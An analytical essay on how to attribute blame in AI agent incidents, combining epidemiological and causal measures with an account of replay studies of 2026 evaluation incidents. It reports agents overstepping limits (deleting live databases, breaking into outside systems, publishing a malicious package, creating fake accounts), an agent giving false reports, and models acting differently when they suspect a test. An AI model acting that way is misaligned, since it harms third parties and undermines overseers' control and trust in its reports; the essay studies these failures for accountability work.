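| xAI, February 2025 | An employee's prompt change | One person | xAI |
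| xAI, May 2025 | Unauthorised prompt change, evaded review | Review process | xAI |
| xAI, July 2025 | Code update that restored old instructions | Harness | xAI |
| SaaStr's founder, customer | Agent ignored orders and gave false reports | The product | Replit |
| Replit, tool vendor and host | Agent could reach live data | Permissions | Replit |
| PocketOS's founder, customer | Cursor's guardrails; Railway's tokens, deletion rules and backups | Tool and host | Cursor and Railway |
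| Railway, host | Agent's choice, broad token, instant deletion, confusing set-up | Token and deletion rules | PocketOS and Railway |

Replit, xAI and OpenAI ended their explanations of the cause at layers they controlled, though OpenAI could have put more weight on the flaws in another company's software. Both customers ended theirs at a layer someone else controlled, and Railway did so in part. Eight accounts of well-known incidents can't establish how common either pattern is, and companies under this much public pressure may admit more than they otherwise would.

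Suppliers seem to stop at a cause they can repair without casting doubt on what they sell. Replit separated its databases and went on selling an agent that had ignored instructions. Railway delayed deletions and went on encouraging customers to connect agents to its service. xAI rewrote a prompt and concluded that its model was not at fault. Amazon blamed the Kiro outage on access controls, not on the agent it sells. These repairs may well be the right ones, since a delay before deletion works whatever the agent does, but they don't show that the model played no part.

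OpenAI is the main exception, because it said that its own training had taught a model to cheat. The admission was less damaging than it might have been, since the model was a research prototype that it never meant to release, and the company stressed that its products have safeguards the test lacked. Still, it kept its largest planned training run on hold afterwards, which is expensive for a company whose business depends on better models. OpenAI blamed its training, safeguards and procedures, but did not blame the people who had decided to run the test that way and to restart it.

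## How to measure causes that act together

Most postmortems list causes without weighing them. OpenAI, for example, named half a dozen factors behind the Hugging Face break-in but didn't estimate how much each one mattered. An insurer or a regulator may want to know what percentage of an incident was due to the model. Epidemiologists, statisticians and philosophers have studied the same kind of question for decades, mostly about diseases, and found that several different percentages can be correct at once.

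A hypothetical company uses a coding agent to maintain its databases. It runs an old model and has no approval step, so no engineer has to confirm risky commands. The table gives the chance that the agent does something destructive in a single task, for the company's actual set-up and three alternatives.

| | No approval step | Approval step |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 1% |
| New model | 3% | 0.5% |

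One day the agent deletes a live database.

### Causes that need each other

A cause rarely produces harm by itself. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) defines a "sufficient cause" as a minimal set of conditions that inevitably produces a disease, and calls each condition a "component cause". Removing any one component makes the rest insufficient. *The causal pie model* illustrates this with a lamp that needs a bulb, a wire, a switch, a grid and a power source. If any one is missing, the lamp gives no light, so each is 100% causative and the system contains "500% causality".

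A sufficient cause of the deletion might be a model inclined to delete, a role that allowed it to, and no one to stop it, all together. Other sufficient causes can lead to the same harm. For example, a reviewer might approve the agent's destructive command because it looks sensible, so the approval step doesn't reduce the risk to zero.

Epidemiologists measure one factor's contribution with the attributable fraction, the share of the risk that would disappear without that factor. Rothman and Greenland give hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer among people who both smoke and drink. The rate is 12 cases per 100,000 person-years, but it would be 3 if the same people didn't smoke and 4 if they didn't drink. Smoking therefore accounts for 75% of the cases and alcohol for 67%.

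In the agent example, replacing the model would cut the risk from 10% to 3%, so the old model's attributable fraction is 70%. Adding the approval step would cut it from 10% to 1%, so the fraction for the missing step is 90%. The two fractions add up to 160%, although both fixes together would remove only 95% of the risk.

The sum exceeds 100% because failures that either fix alone would have prevented count towards both fractions. In 1,000 tasks, the company's actual set-up produces 100 destructive actions. On the simplest assumptions, either fix alone would have prevented 65 of them, only the approval step would have prevented another 25, only the new model would have prevented another 5, and the last 5 would have happened anyway.

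People often subtract one cause's share from 100% and assume that other causes can explain only the remainder. Rothman and Greenland describe a 1970s paper that linked as much as 40% of cancer to people's jobs. Critics replied that smoking, diet and alcohol already explained so much cancer that far less than 40% was left. The 40% may have been wrong, but the objection was fallacious, because smoking and an occupational exposure can both contribute to the same case. The study of 202 AI incidents attributed 58% to organisational causes, and it would be the same mistake to conclude that the technology mattered in at most 42%.

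*On causal and preventive interdependence* (Pearce and Greenland, 2022) recommends presenting the separate and joint effects of two exposures side by side. For AI incidents, that would mean publishing all four rates in the table above, which are more informative than any percentage calculated from them.

### Dividing the overlap

Some people will still want shares that add up to 100%, perhaps because two companies have agreed to split a bill. The geneticist Richard Lewontin explained in 1974 why we can't calculate such shares from the facts alone (*The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, Lewontin 2006). If two men lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting the bricks he laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, Lewontin says it would be absurd to compare the volumes of mortar and bricks. When causes interact, he writes, it is "conceptually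 impossible" to say how much of a single event each one caused.

Any division therefore needs a convention. One is to make the fixes in a set order and credit each with the further reduction in risk it brings. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* gives an example in which smoking accounted for 41.2% of chronic cough, and smoking and workplace dust together for 51.2%. Dust is therefore credited with only 10% if it comes second. In the agent example, the model's share of the removable risk is 74% if the company replaces the model first, but 5% if it adds the approval step first.

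The Shapley division, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, averages each factor's contribution over all possible orders, so there is no need to choose one. With two factors, there are only two orders.

| | Effect of replacing the model | Effect of adding the approval step |
|---|---|---|
| Model replaced first | 10 − 3 = 7 points | 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 points |
| Approval step added first | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points | 10 − 1 = 9 points |
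| Average | 3.75 points | 5.75 points |
| Share of the 9.5-point excess | 39% | 61% |

The excess is the actual risk of 10% minus the 0.5% that would remain after both fixes. Cox (1985) argued in *A New Measure of Attributable Risk for Public Health Applications* that a division borrowed from game theory is the only one that satisfies three principles of risk accounting. That is a good reason to use it if everyone accepts the principles.

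In this example, the Shapley division gives each factor half of the 65 failures that either fix would have prevented. The model gets its own 5 plus 32.5, and the missing step gets its own 25 plus 32.5. Epidemiologists have also divided such overlaps in proportion to each factor's separate effect, which here is 5 to 25. That method favors the developer, because it lowers the model's share from 39% to 17%.

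### Changing the comparison

The shares also depend on which model the analyst imagines in place of the old one. The example uses the new model, but the analyst could instead use a typical competing model from the time of the incident or a much safer one released later.

| Comparison model | Risk without approval step | Risk with approval step | Old model's Shapley share | Missing step's Shapley share |
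|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical rival at the time | 8% | 0.9% | 12% | 88% |
| New model | 3% | 0.5% | 39% | 61% |
| Much safer later model | 0.2% | 0.1% | 54% | 46% |

The incident is the same in every row, but the old model gets almost none of the responsibility when compared with its contemporaries and most of it when compared with its best successor. Saying that "the model was 39% of the cause" therefore means little without a stated comparison. The approval step also needs a stated comparison, since a tired reviewer who approves everything would prevent far fewer deletions than a careful one.

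Rothman and Greenland retell an old example about yellow shanks, a trait that fowl with certain genes develop if they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees yellow shanks in only one and concludes that the trait is genetic. Another farmer keeps only the susceptible strain, feeds some birds yellow corn and others white corn, and concludes that the trait comes from diet.

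Developers and deployers are in much the same position as the two farmers. A developer sells one model to many customers, and if only those without an approval step lose databases, it will attribute the losses to deployment. A deployer that tries several models with the same loose permissions, and loses a database with only one of them, will attribute the loss to the model. Both can be honest and have good data, but each has seen only one of the two causes vary.

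### The probability of necessity

An attributable fraction describes many tasks, whereas a court has to decide about one deletion. The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined a measure for single events in 1999, the probability of necessity. It is the probability that the harm would not have happened without the factor, given that both the factor and the harm did occur:

PN = P(no harm if the factor had been absent | factor present and harm occurred)

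This is close to the but-for test, but expressed as a probability. Nobody can observe this probability directly, because the same task can't both have and lack an approval step. Tian and Pearl (2013) show in *Probabilities of Causation* that it equals the attributable fraction under two assumptions.

The first assumption is that there is no confounding, meaning that the tasks with and without the factor were otherwise comparable. Suppose deployers kept the old model mainly for messy databases, where the new model would have failed in 9% of tasks. Comparing the old model's 10% failure rate with the new model's 3% on tidier databases would still attribute 70% of the old model's failures to using that model, but switching models would have prevented only 10% of them. A company can avoid this problem by assigning tasks to the two models at random.

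The second assumption, monotonicity, is that the factor never prevents harm. When the factor is the old model, this means that the new model never fails at a task the old one would have completed safely. In 1,000 tasks, the old model fails 100 times and the new one 30. If those 30 are all tasks where the old model failed too, switching to the new model would have prevented 70 of the 100 failures. If they are all tasks the old model completed safely, switching would have prevented all 100 failures and caused 30 new ones. The failure rates are the same in both cases, but the probability of necessity is 70% in the first and 100% in the second.

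This assumption is risky for AI models, because retraining can make a model better at some tasks and worse at others. It is easier to accept for an approval step, though engineers might write instructions less carefully if they expect someone else to catch mistakes. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) states that, even in a randomised experiment, the two measures are equal only if monotonicity holds.

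Without monotonicity, the attributable fraction is still a lower bound on the probability of necessity, as long as there is no confounding. That probability is then between 70% and 100% for the old model and between 90% and 100% for the missing step. *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (2026) recommends reporting a range like this when the stronger assumptions are not credible.

Tian and Pearl note that courts have often held a defendant responsible if the exposure more than doubled the risk. This rule is cautious because a doubled risk implies a probability of necessity of at least 50%. The old model more than tripled the risk, and the missing step multiplied it by ten, so each was more likely than not necessary for the deletion. A jury that found both companies careless would still need another standard to divide the fault between them.

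### Actual causes and degrees of responsibility

The but-for test fails when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. Suppose the agent and a faulty clean-up script written by the deployer's staff both delete the database at the same moment. If either one had been absent, the other would still have deleted it, so the test implies that neither was a cause.

This can mislead experimenters as well as lawyers. Gatto and Campbell (2010) show in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* that a true cause can look harmless if another sufficient cause is often present. If the faulty script ran every night, a trial might find that switching to a safer model saved no databases.

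Pearl and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern proposed a definition of "actual cause" that handles such cases. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) explains its three conditions. First, the factor and the harm must both have occurred. Second, the harm must depend on the factor under some setting of the other factors. Third, the cause must contain no irrelevant details, such as the day the agent ran the command. In the example, the deletion would have depended on the agent if the script hadn't run, so the agent was an actual cause. The same reasoning makes the script an actual cause.

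A further restriction in the second condition excludes causes that came too late. If the script was due to run a minute after the agent, it would have found nothing to delete, and the definition correctly counts only the agent as a cause. However, the analyst has to include in the causal model which command reached the database. If the model includes only the fact that both commands were issued, both will count as causes.

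In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern turn this yes-or-no definition into a degree of responsibility, 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the harm depended on a given factor. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the winner's voters has a responsibility of 1, because any one of them could have reversed the result by switching. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other votes would have to change first, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6.

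| Case | k for each factor | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| The deletion needed both the model's bad command and the missing approval step | 0 | 1 for each |
| The agent and the script each deleted the database at the same moment | 1 | 1/2 for each |

These numbers add up to 2 in the first case, so they are not shares of responsibility. If the agent found five leaked passwords and any one would have let it in, each leak has a responsibility of only 1/5. Oddly, this means an employee who leaked a password is less responsible if four colleagues did the same. Halpern concedes that the formula is "naive" and considers others that weight the factors or reduce responsibility faster as k grows.

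Chockler and Halpern also suggest using the formula to measure how well a system tolerates faults, which seems more useful for AI agents. A safeguard with a responsibility of 1 for keeping a database safe is a single point of failure. If any one of three safeguards would have been enough, each has a responsibility of 1/3, and the database would stay safe if any two failed.

They separately define a degree of blame, which depends on what someone knew beforehand. It is the average responsibility the person's action would have across the situations they considered possible, weighted by how likely they thought each one was. Suppose an engineer starts the agent believing there is a 1% chance it will delete something, and that nothing will be deleted if the agent isn't started. The engineer's degree of blame is 0.01. If the engineer should have read test results that put the risk at 10%, it rises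 to 0.1. The definition leaves out the person's intentions and the alternatives open to them, so it measures only part of what people normally mean by fault.

### What counts as normal

People often agree on every causal link and still name different causes. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) traces many of these disagreements to different ideas of what is normal. People rarely say that oxygen caused a forest fire, although the fire needed it, because oxygen is always there and they look for whatever was unusual.

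"Normal" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. If most companies let coding agents run unattended, a missing approval step is normal in the first sense, and the agent's deletion stands out as abnormal. If a company's rules require approval, the missing step stands out instead. In experiments that Halpern and Hitchcock cite, people were more likely to call an action a cause if it broke a policy. A developer can therefore make its customers look more like the cause by writing a manual that requires constant supervision, even if it knows few will comply.

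Halpern and Hitchcock accept that this makes judgements of actual causation value-laden, but they argue that the underlying causal structure remains objective. In the example, the four failure rates are facts, whereas "the deployer caused it" also involves a view about what deployers should do. They add that people can give rational grounds for or against a choice of what counts as normal. For instance, Halpern points out that if a seat belt breaks in a crash, people can compare it with a legal standard of strength. They call the belt a cause if it fell short of the standard, and otherwise blame the circumstances of the crash. Coding agents have no comparable standard for how often they may delete live databases, so each party can propose a standard that suits it.

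Researchers who build tests for AI systems face the same choice. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) presents a benchmark of failures in systems made of several AI agents. If one agent invents a fact and a later agent fails to check it as it was supposed to, the benchmark's labels attribute the failure to the checker, because the system could still have recovered until then. This rule is reasonable for engineers who want to find the point after which a run could no longer recover, but applied to a deployed product, it would tend to attribute failures to the customer, who has usually agreed to check outputs.

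### Measures for agents and their supervisors

Several researchers have applied these measures to automated agents. *CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) simulates agents that handle problem payments while messages between the bank, the payment processor and other systems get lost or delayed. Sharma planted known causes in 545 episodes. A single fault caused the loss in 169 episodes, two faults were both needed in 126, either of two faults was enough in 70, and the agent itself made the mistake in 180.

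A method that could change only the agent's steps attributed losses to the agent every time, including $114,383 that faulty messages had caused. Sharma acknowledges that this result was inevitable, because the method could not attribute losses to anything else. The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy has a similar flaw because it covers only technical causes.

Repairing one fault at a time identified the cause correctly in every episode with a single fault or two necessary ones. It failed in all 70 episodes where either fault alone was enough to cause the loss, because repairing just one changed nothing. Searching for the smallest set of faults whose joint repair removed the loss worked every time. The search took an average of 2.3 re-runs per episode, compared with 280 for a method that included a full Shapley division. Someone who only wants to know what to fix therefore has little reason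 to calculate each fault's percentage share.

In one episode, a customer's payment went through, but the message confirming it never reached the processor. The agent kept checking and then escalated the case, and the merchant lost $28. The Shapley division assigned $14 to the lost message and $14 to a second message that arrived out of order, since repairing either would have prevented the loss. The agent-only method attributed the full $28 to the agent for not shipping the goods immediately, even though it had no evidence that the customer had paid.

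The simulation also clearly violated monotonicity. One agent shipped goods at the first sign of payment, and the faults reduced its losses on balance because they sometimes blocked the message that would have prompted a bad decision. Sharma tested only fixed programs, which behave identically in every re-run, so it is unclear how well the methods would work on language models. The frequency of each kind of fault also came from the simulator, not from real payment systems.

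A language model can take different actions when given the same prompt. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) handles this randomness by sampling a step repeatedly and measuring how the range of outcomes shifts. When steps interact, it uses Shapley values. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) proves that using Shapley values to divide responsibility among agents meets certain standards of fairness and consistency. The agents in that paper can also weigh responsibility against reward when they choose a strategy.

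Not everyone thinks hypothetical re-runs are the right evidence. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) contrasts them with an approach based on how agents pass on, reuse and transform each other's text in the original run. This approach can show that one agent's text ended up in a destructive command, but not, by itself, that the command would have been different without that text.

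When people work with AI, responsibility depends as much on what each party could have known as on what it did. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) argue in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* that methods based on actual causes and Shapley values tend to put too much blame on whoever contributed most to an outcome. Their method also considers how much each party could be expected to know. An engineer who approves the agent's command may be a but-for cause of the deletion, but bears little responsibility if the agent described the command as a routine backup. Without such an adjustment, a causal calculation could reproduce the moral crumple zone, in which a person is blamed for a failure they had little control over.

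### Choosing a measure

The right measure depends on the decision someone has to make.

| Practical question | Measure | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Which single fix would remove the most risk? | Attributable fraction | 90% for the approval step, 70% for the new model |
| What would a new model add once approvals are in place? | Further reduction after the first fix | 0.5 percentage points |
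| Would this deletion probably not have happened without the factor? | Probability of necessity | At least 90% for the missing step and 70% for the old model, without confounding |
| Did the agent contribute, even if something else would have done the same damage? | Actual cause | Yes, if its command reached the database |
| Does the database depend on one safeguard? | Degree of responsibility for keeping it safe | 1 if there is only one effective safeguard |
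| How much risk did the engineer knowingly take? | Degree of blame | 0.01 or 0.1, depending on what the engineer should have read |
| How should two companies split a loss they have agreed to share? | Shapley division | 39% and 61%, compared with the new model |

The first two rows are the most useful for preventing the next deletion. A company can calculate them without dividing the overlap if it knows its failure rates, which it could estimate by testing different set-ups.

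The Shapley division is better for sharing a bill, but only if the parties accept its equal split and agree on a comparison. A developer and a deployer that want to use it should name the comparison model and the expected approval step in their contract, because after an incident each will know which comparison would cost it less.

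## How to test an attribution by replaying the incident

After an incident involving an AI agent, an investigator can restart the same model partway through the record with one thing changed. This comes unusually close to showing what would have happened otherwise. Anthropic did this in 2026 after its models got into other organisations' systems, and then revised its account of the cause.

### Three accounts in six weeks

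In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 records of its own cybersecurity tests for signs that a model had reached the internet. It found three incidents, which it described on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. All three happened during "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a fictional company's machines and find a hidden piece of information.

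An outside firm, Irregular, had built the test environments. In its prompts, Anthropic told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the environments had a live connection because the two companies had misunderstood each other. Anthropic also set no limits in the prompts on where the models could look. Like OpenAI in its own hacking test, Anthropic had turned off the filters that its released products use to block hacking.

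Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional one with almost the same name and took the real company's user data. An internal research model lost contact with its assigned target, attacked an unrelated company instead, and stopped when it recognised that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry that most Python software is installed from. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

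Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It argued that the models had been misinformed about the internet and so believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they found were simulated. Its evidence was mostly the models' written reasoning, in which Mythos 5 kept describing the internet as a simulation.

A month later, Anthropic still blamed operational security in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), but added two faults in the models. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on. The other was a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

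The third account, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), appeared on 9 September. In it, Anthropic withdrew its claim about what the models had believed, saying it should not have relied only on their stated beliefs. It still called the configuration error the "proximate cause", but said the error had exposed a second failure, in the models' behaviour. It also reported a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed.

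Between July and September, Anthropic learned more about how the models behaved when given different facts, while the facts about the network stayed the same. Its postmortem became more critical of the product as the investigation went on, whereas most companies' postmortems end at a cause that doesn't cast doubt on the product.

### Cutting, editing and resampling

Anthropic calls its method resampling, and it is a form of counterfactual replay. It has four steps:

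1. Cut the transcript of the incident at a chosen point, such as just before the model commits to a harmful plan.
2. Edit one thing in what the model has seen so far. For example, add a sign that a website is real.
3. Let the model continue from there many times, and do the same with the unedited transcript.
4. Grade each continuation for whether the model took the harmful action, and compare the two rates.

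If the continuation lasts more than one step, another AI model simulates the computers' responses, so nothing reaches a real system. A third model grades the continuation.

The repetition matters because a single run can mislead. In July, Anthropic found it somewhat reassuring, and a sign of progress, that its newest model, the internal research model, had stopped after identifying its target as real. But when Anthropic restarted that model from the same point and let it take up to ten more actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of replays, so the original outcome was lucky.

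A replay shows how much an edit changes the chance of the harmful action from the point of the edit onwards, given everything the model has already done. It can't show how often a fresh run would have reached that point, so it measures something narrower than the attributable fractions that epidemiologists calculate.

### What stopped Mythos 5

Anthropic first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet. It showed each tool output from the incident to separate copies of the model, one at a time and without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled only three outputs that way, or about 1%. It had described 72% as part of a simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27%.

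Anthropic is probably right to conclude that the context biased the model's reading of the evidence, but the comparison doesn't show which part of the context was responsible. The copies saw the outputs without the earlier conversation, which included the prompt's false statement that there was no internet access. Some of the gap between 79% and 1% may therefore be due to the people who wrote the prompt. The copies also had to answer a direct question, which the model could ignore during the incident.

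Edited replays are better evidence because they keep the context and change one part of it. Anthropic restarted the model just before it committed to publishing the package and made the signs of a real network stronger. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went beyond its test environment stayed at about 45%. In one replay, it wrote that this looked like the real index or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

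This is a serious problem for the July explanation. If a mistaken belief had been driving the model, weakening that belief should have made it more cautious. But a model that says a target "might" be real may still think it probably isn't. Anthropic then added a line to a tool output saying that the server was live on the public internet and not a replica. After that, the model never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do it. The false belief therefore made some difference, but only complete certainty that the server was real removed its effect.

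Anthropic also tried inserting a message that only the systems named in the task were in scope.

| Position of the reminder | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| Immediately before the next action | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The reminder lost more than half its effect within three turns, in an incident that lasted almost 1,900 actions. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model's own recent activity outweighs an earlier instruction. But these replays began mid-attack, so they don't show how well the same reminder would have worked in the original prompt.

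### Different causes in the other incidents

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake, which was about permission. When Anthropic paused its transcript and asked whether the target was a real company, it answered yes 89% of the time. It also answered 75% of the time that it had permission to be there. Adding a record that showed a long-established business barely changed its behavior. It engaged with the company's systems in 67% of replays with the record and 69% without it. A banner stating that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, mostly harmless reading of pages and data, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero. Clearer rules would therefore have helped Opus 4.7 more than clearer signs that the company was real.

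Anthropic tested the harness's role in the internal research model's incident by replaying it. The model's target had disappeared because the environment automatically shut down after 24 hours, and the model had no approved way to give up. In replays where the instructions offered a command for ending an impossible task without penalty, the model used the command every time within four turns of losing its target. In the January incident, the early version of Opus 4.6 had such a command. It tried to quit when it accidentally made its target unreachable, but the command failed because of another configuration error, and it tried seven more times before the session ended. Anthropic has not replayed that incident, but a working command would probably have prevented it.

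### Putting another model in the same position

An investigator can also keep the transcript and change the model. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it went ahead on the next turn in about 77% of replays. The later Mythos 5.1 went ahead in about 15%, and Opus 5 in none. (The 77% differs from the 45% above, presumably because the two experiments counted different actions over different numbers of turns.)

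A model that is safer in one situation may not be safer in another, so these figures alone don't show that a developer has fixed the problem. The ranking was different when Anthropic replayed the internal research model's transcript from the point where that model began to engage other companies' machines. Opus 5 almost never held back, while Mythos 5 held back in about 38% of replays and the older Opus 4.6 in about 85%.

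One weakness of these swaps is that the new model inherits hundreds of actions it might never have taken and has only one turn to object. Anthropic therefore also built simulated exercises in which each model started from the beginning. The task could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, and an automated auditor simulated the internet. A run counted as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted something malicious, deceived a person or broke into an outsider's system. Out of 150 runs, Anthropic reports rates of 82% for Mythos 5, 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Five other models had rates between 12% and 39%.

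The auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment. In every harmful run, the model seemed to think, correctly, that something was fake. Mythos 5 treated the infrastructure as real but the people as bots or actors in 24% of its harmful runs. Still, the gap between 82% and about 32% is large, and all the models faced the same kind of exercise, so this is good evidence that the choice of model mattered.

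A model is the result of its developer's decisions, and Anthropic traced one of them. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, and only one version's training included deliberately impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic released the other version because staff found it more usable and thought the impossible tasks might be making the model lazy. It now calls leaving those tasks out a mistake.

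To test this, Anthropic took a copy of the model from midway through training and continued training it on a wider set of such tasks. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better, the copy averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. The test replayed the training rather than the incident. It used only 12 scenarios, and the wider set was not available when Anthropic made the original choice, so it doesn't show exactly what the rejected version would have done. The result still moves part of the attribution from the model to the people who chose which version to release.

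### More than one layer made the difference

Taken together, the tests cover nearly every layer of the deployed system.

| Layer | What would have been different | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Opus 5 instead of Mythos 5 at the decision to publish | Share going ahead falls from about 77% to zero |
| Harness | A working way to abandon the task | Internal research model quits every time within four turns |
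| Permissions | No connection to the internet | Not replayed, but the attacks could not have reached outsiders |
| Safeguards | Filters from released products switched on | They flag over 40% of turns in each of the three main incidents, and one flag is enough to end a session |
| Instruction | A fresh reminder of what is in scope | Mythos 5 stops in 90% of replays |

Several of these changes would each have prevented most or all of the harm, so their attributable fractions would add up to far more than 100%. The July account was right that a sealed network would have been enough, but wrong to treat this as a reason to look less closely at the model. It would also be wrong to conclude from the later accounts that the network was unimportant, since outsiders were harmed only because the connection was open.

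Anthropic's prompt told the models that there was no internet, which may have done more damage than not mentioning it, because it gave them a reason to treat the real internet as fake. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims about the environment. An instruction still applies even if the network is misconfigured. Partners must also check that the network is sealed and that each exercise can be solved.

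### A second set of replays

A similar incident happened during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real person's software project and created fake accounts to press for its approval. AISI had deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model acted outside its permitted limits in 9 of 43 runs.

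In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed that incident for AISI by editing a different part of the record. When an agent's transcript becomes too long, the harness replaces it with a summary, and the model continues from that. The researchers added to the summary up to 16 statements indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the maintainer.

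After about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 edits, it still attacked in every replay. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Five other models, including two from OpenAI, also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm, and Opus 5.5 was the only model that did not.

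This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one plain statement about the network stopped the original attack. Placement may explain the difference. Anthropic put its statement in the latest tool output, while AISI edited a summary that got older with every turn. The effect of Anthropic's scope reminder also weakened quickly with distance. Nobody has tested this explanation by moving the same sentence between the two places.

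AISI also ran 100 simulated scenarios from the start, as Anthropic had. The rates were very different.

| Model | Anthropic: any severely harmful action | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

AISI counted only the last stage of one kind of attack, so its rates should be lower. Mythos 5 was the worst of these models by a wide margin in both studies. That finding is fairly secure, but the absolute rates are not, because Opus 5's rate was 31% in one study and 1% in the other.

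### Limits of the replays

The simulated computers may be the biggest weakness of replays, because a model that notices it is in a simulation may behave differently, and some models notice often. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their replays because, in their 100 scenarios, it stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated.

A model may also act more carefully because it suspects it is being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs, while Anthropic's newer models did so much more often. The researchers can't tell how much of the newer models' improvement comes from better values and how much from recognising the test. The same uncertainty affects Anthropic's model swaps, because a suspicious model and a cautious one look the same in a replay.

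Machine graders also make errors. Anthropic read through flagged outputs but could not check all of them by hand. It has most confidence in comparisons between edited and unedited replays, since a grader that is too strict will usually be too strict with both. The finding that the actions barely changed is therefore probably more reliable than the 45% figure.

Anthropic was also studying its own product, and it chose the cutting points, the edits and the graders. Its account is more self-critical than most, but some of its summaries are a little imprecise. For example, Anthropic says that Mythos 5 was the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox in another set of simulations, but its chart shows a rate of 59% for Mythos 5 and 70% for the older Sonnet 4.6. The error makes Mythos 5 look more exceptional than it was, which suits Anthropic because it has since replaced that model.

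AISI provides a partial check because it ran separate experiments with full access to the models' reasoning. But it worked closely with Anthropic, used a version of the same auditing software, and had a stake in the outcome because it had left internet access enabled. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that test environments have to prevent harm however the model behaves, and doesn't use the model's behaviour as an excuse.

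METR, the nonprofit that examined the Hugging Face break-in, agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents independently. The agreement covers an initial eight weeks, gives METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets staff share confidential information. AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR. METR doesn't appear to have published its findings yet. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October, is a different review. It was based solely on a company report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication.

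An outside team could learn a lot by choosing its own edits. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so others can propose edits to it. But to run the same test, they would need access to that version of the model, and many would have to ask the developer for it.

### Searching a log for the failing step

Replaying one incident in this depth takes a lot of work. Most companies would settle for a tool that finds the step in an agent's log where things went wrong. Researchers have been trying to build one, mainly for systems where several AI agents work on a task together.

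*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known test, Who&When, which contains 184 failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. Each task is labeled with the agent and step responsible for the failure. A mistake is "decisive" if replacing it with a correct action would have turned the failure into a success, and the label identifies the earliest decisive mistake.

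The definition differs from a real replay because it assumes that the agents' later actions are corrected too, whereas in a real re-run a second agent might still ruin the task. The labels also come from three experts who read the logs, not from re-running the systems. The experts spent about 84 hours labeling and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them.

The researchers then asked language models to find the same mistakes. The models named the agent most accurately when given the whole log at once. They were right 53.5% of the time, while random guessing, averaged the same way, would be right about 21% of the time. They named the step most accurately when shown the log one step at a time, but their 14.2% accuracy was hardly better than the roughly 12% expected from guessing.

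Accuracy also fell as logs got longer. In logs of 93 to 130 steps, the methods almost never found the step where the decisive mistake happened, and the Mythos 5 transcript is more than ten times as long. The methods were more useful across many failures of one system, where they correctly identified the agent that most often made the decisive mistake. That may be all an engineer needs to decide what to repair first.

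Most of these results come from GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and current models would probably do better. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) describes several specialised methods, including AgenTracer, a small model trained on counterfactual replays. This approach is promising because the expensive replays are needed only once, to produce training examples.

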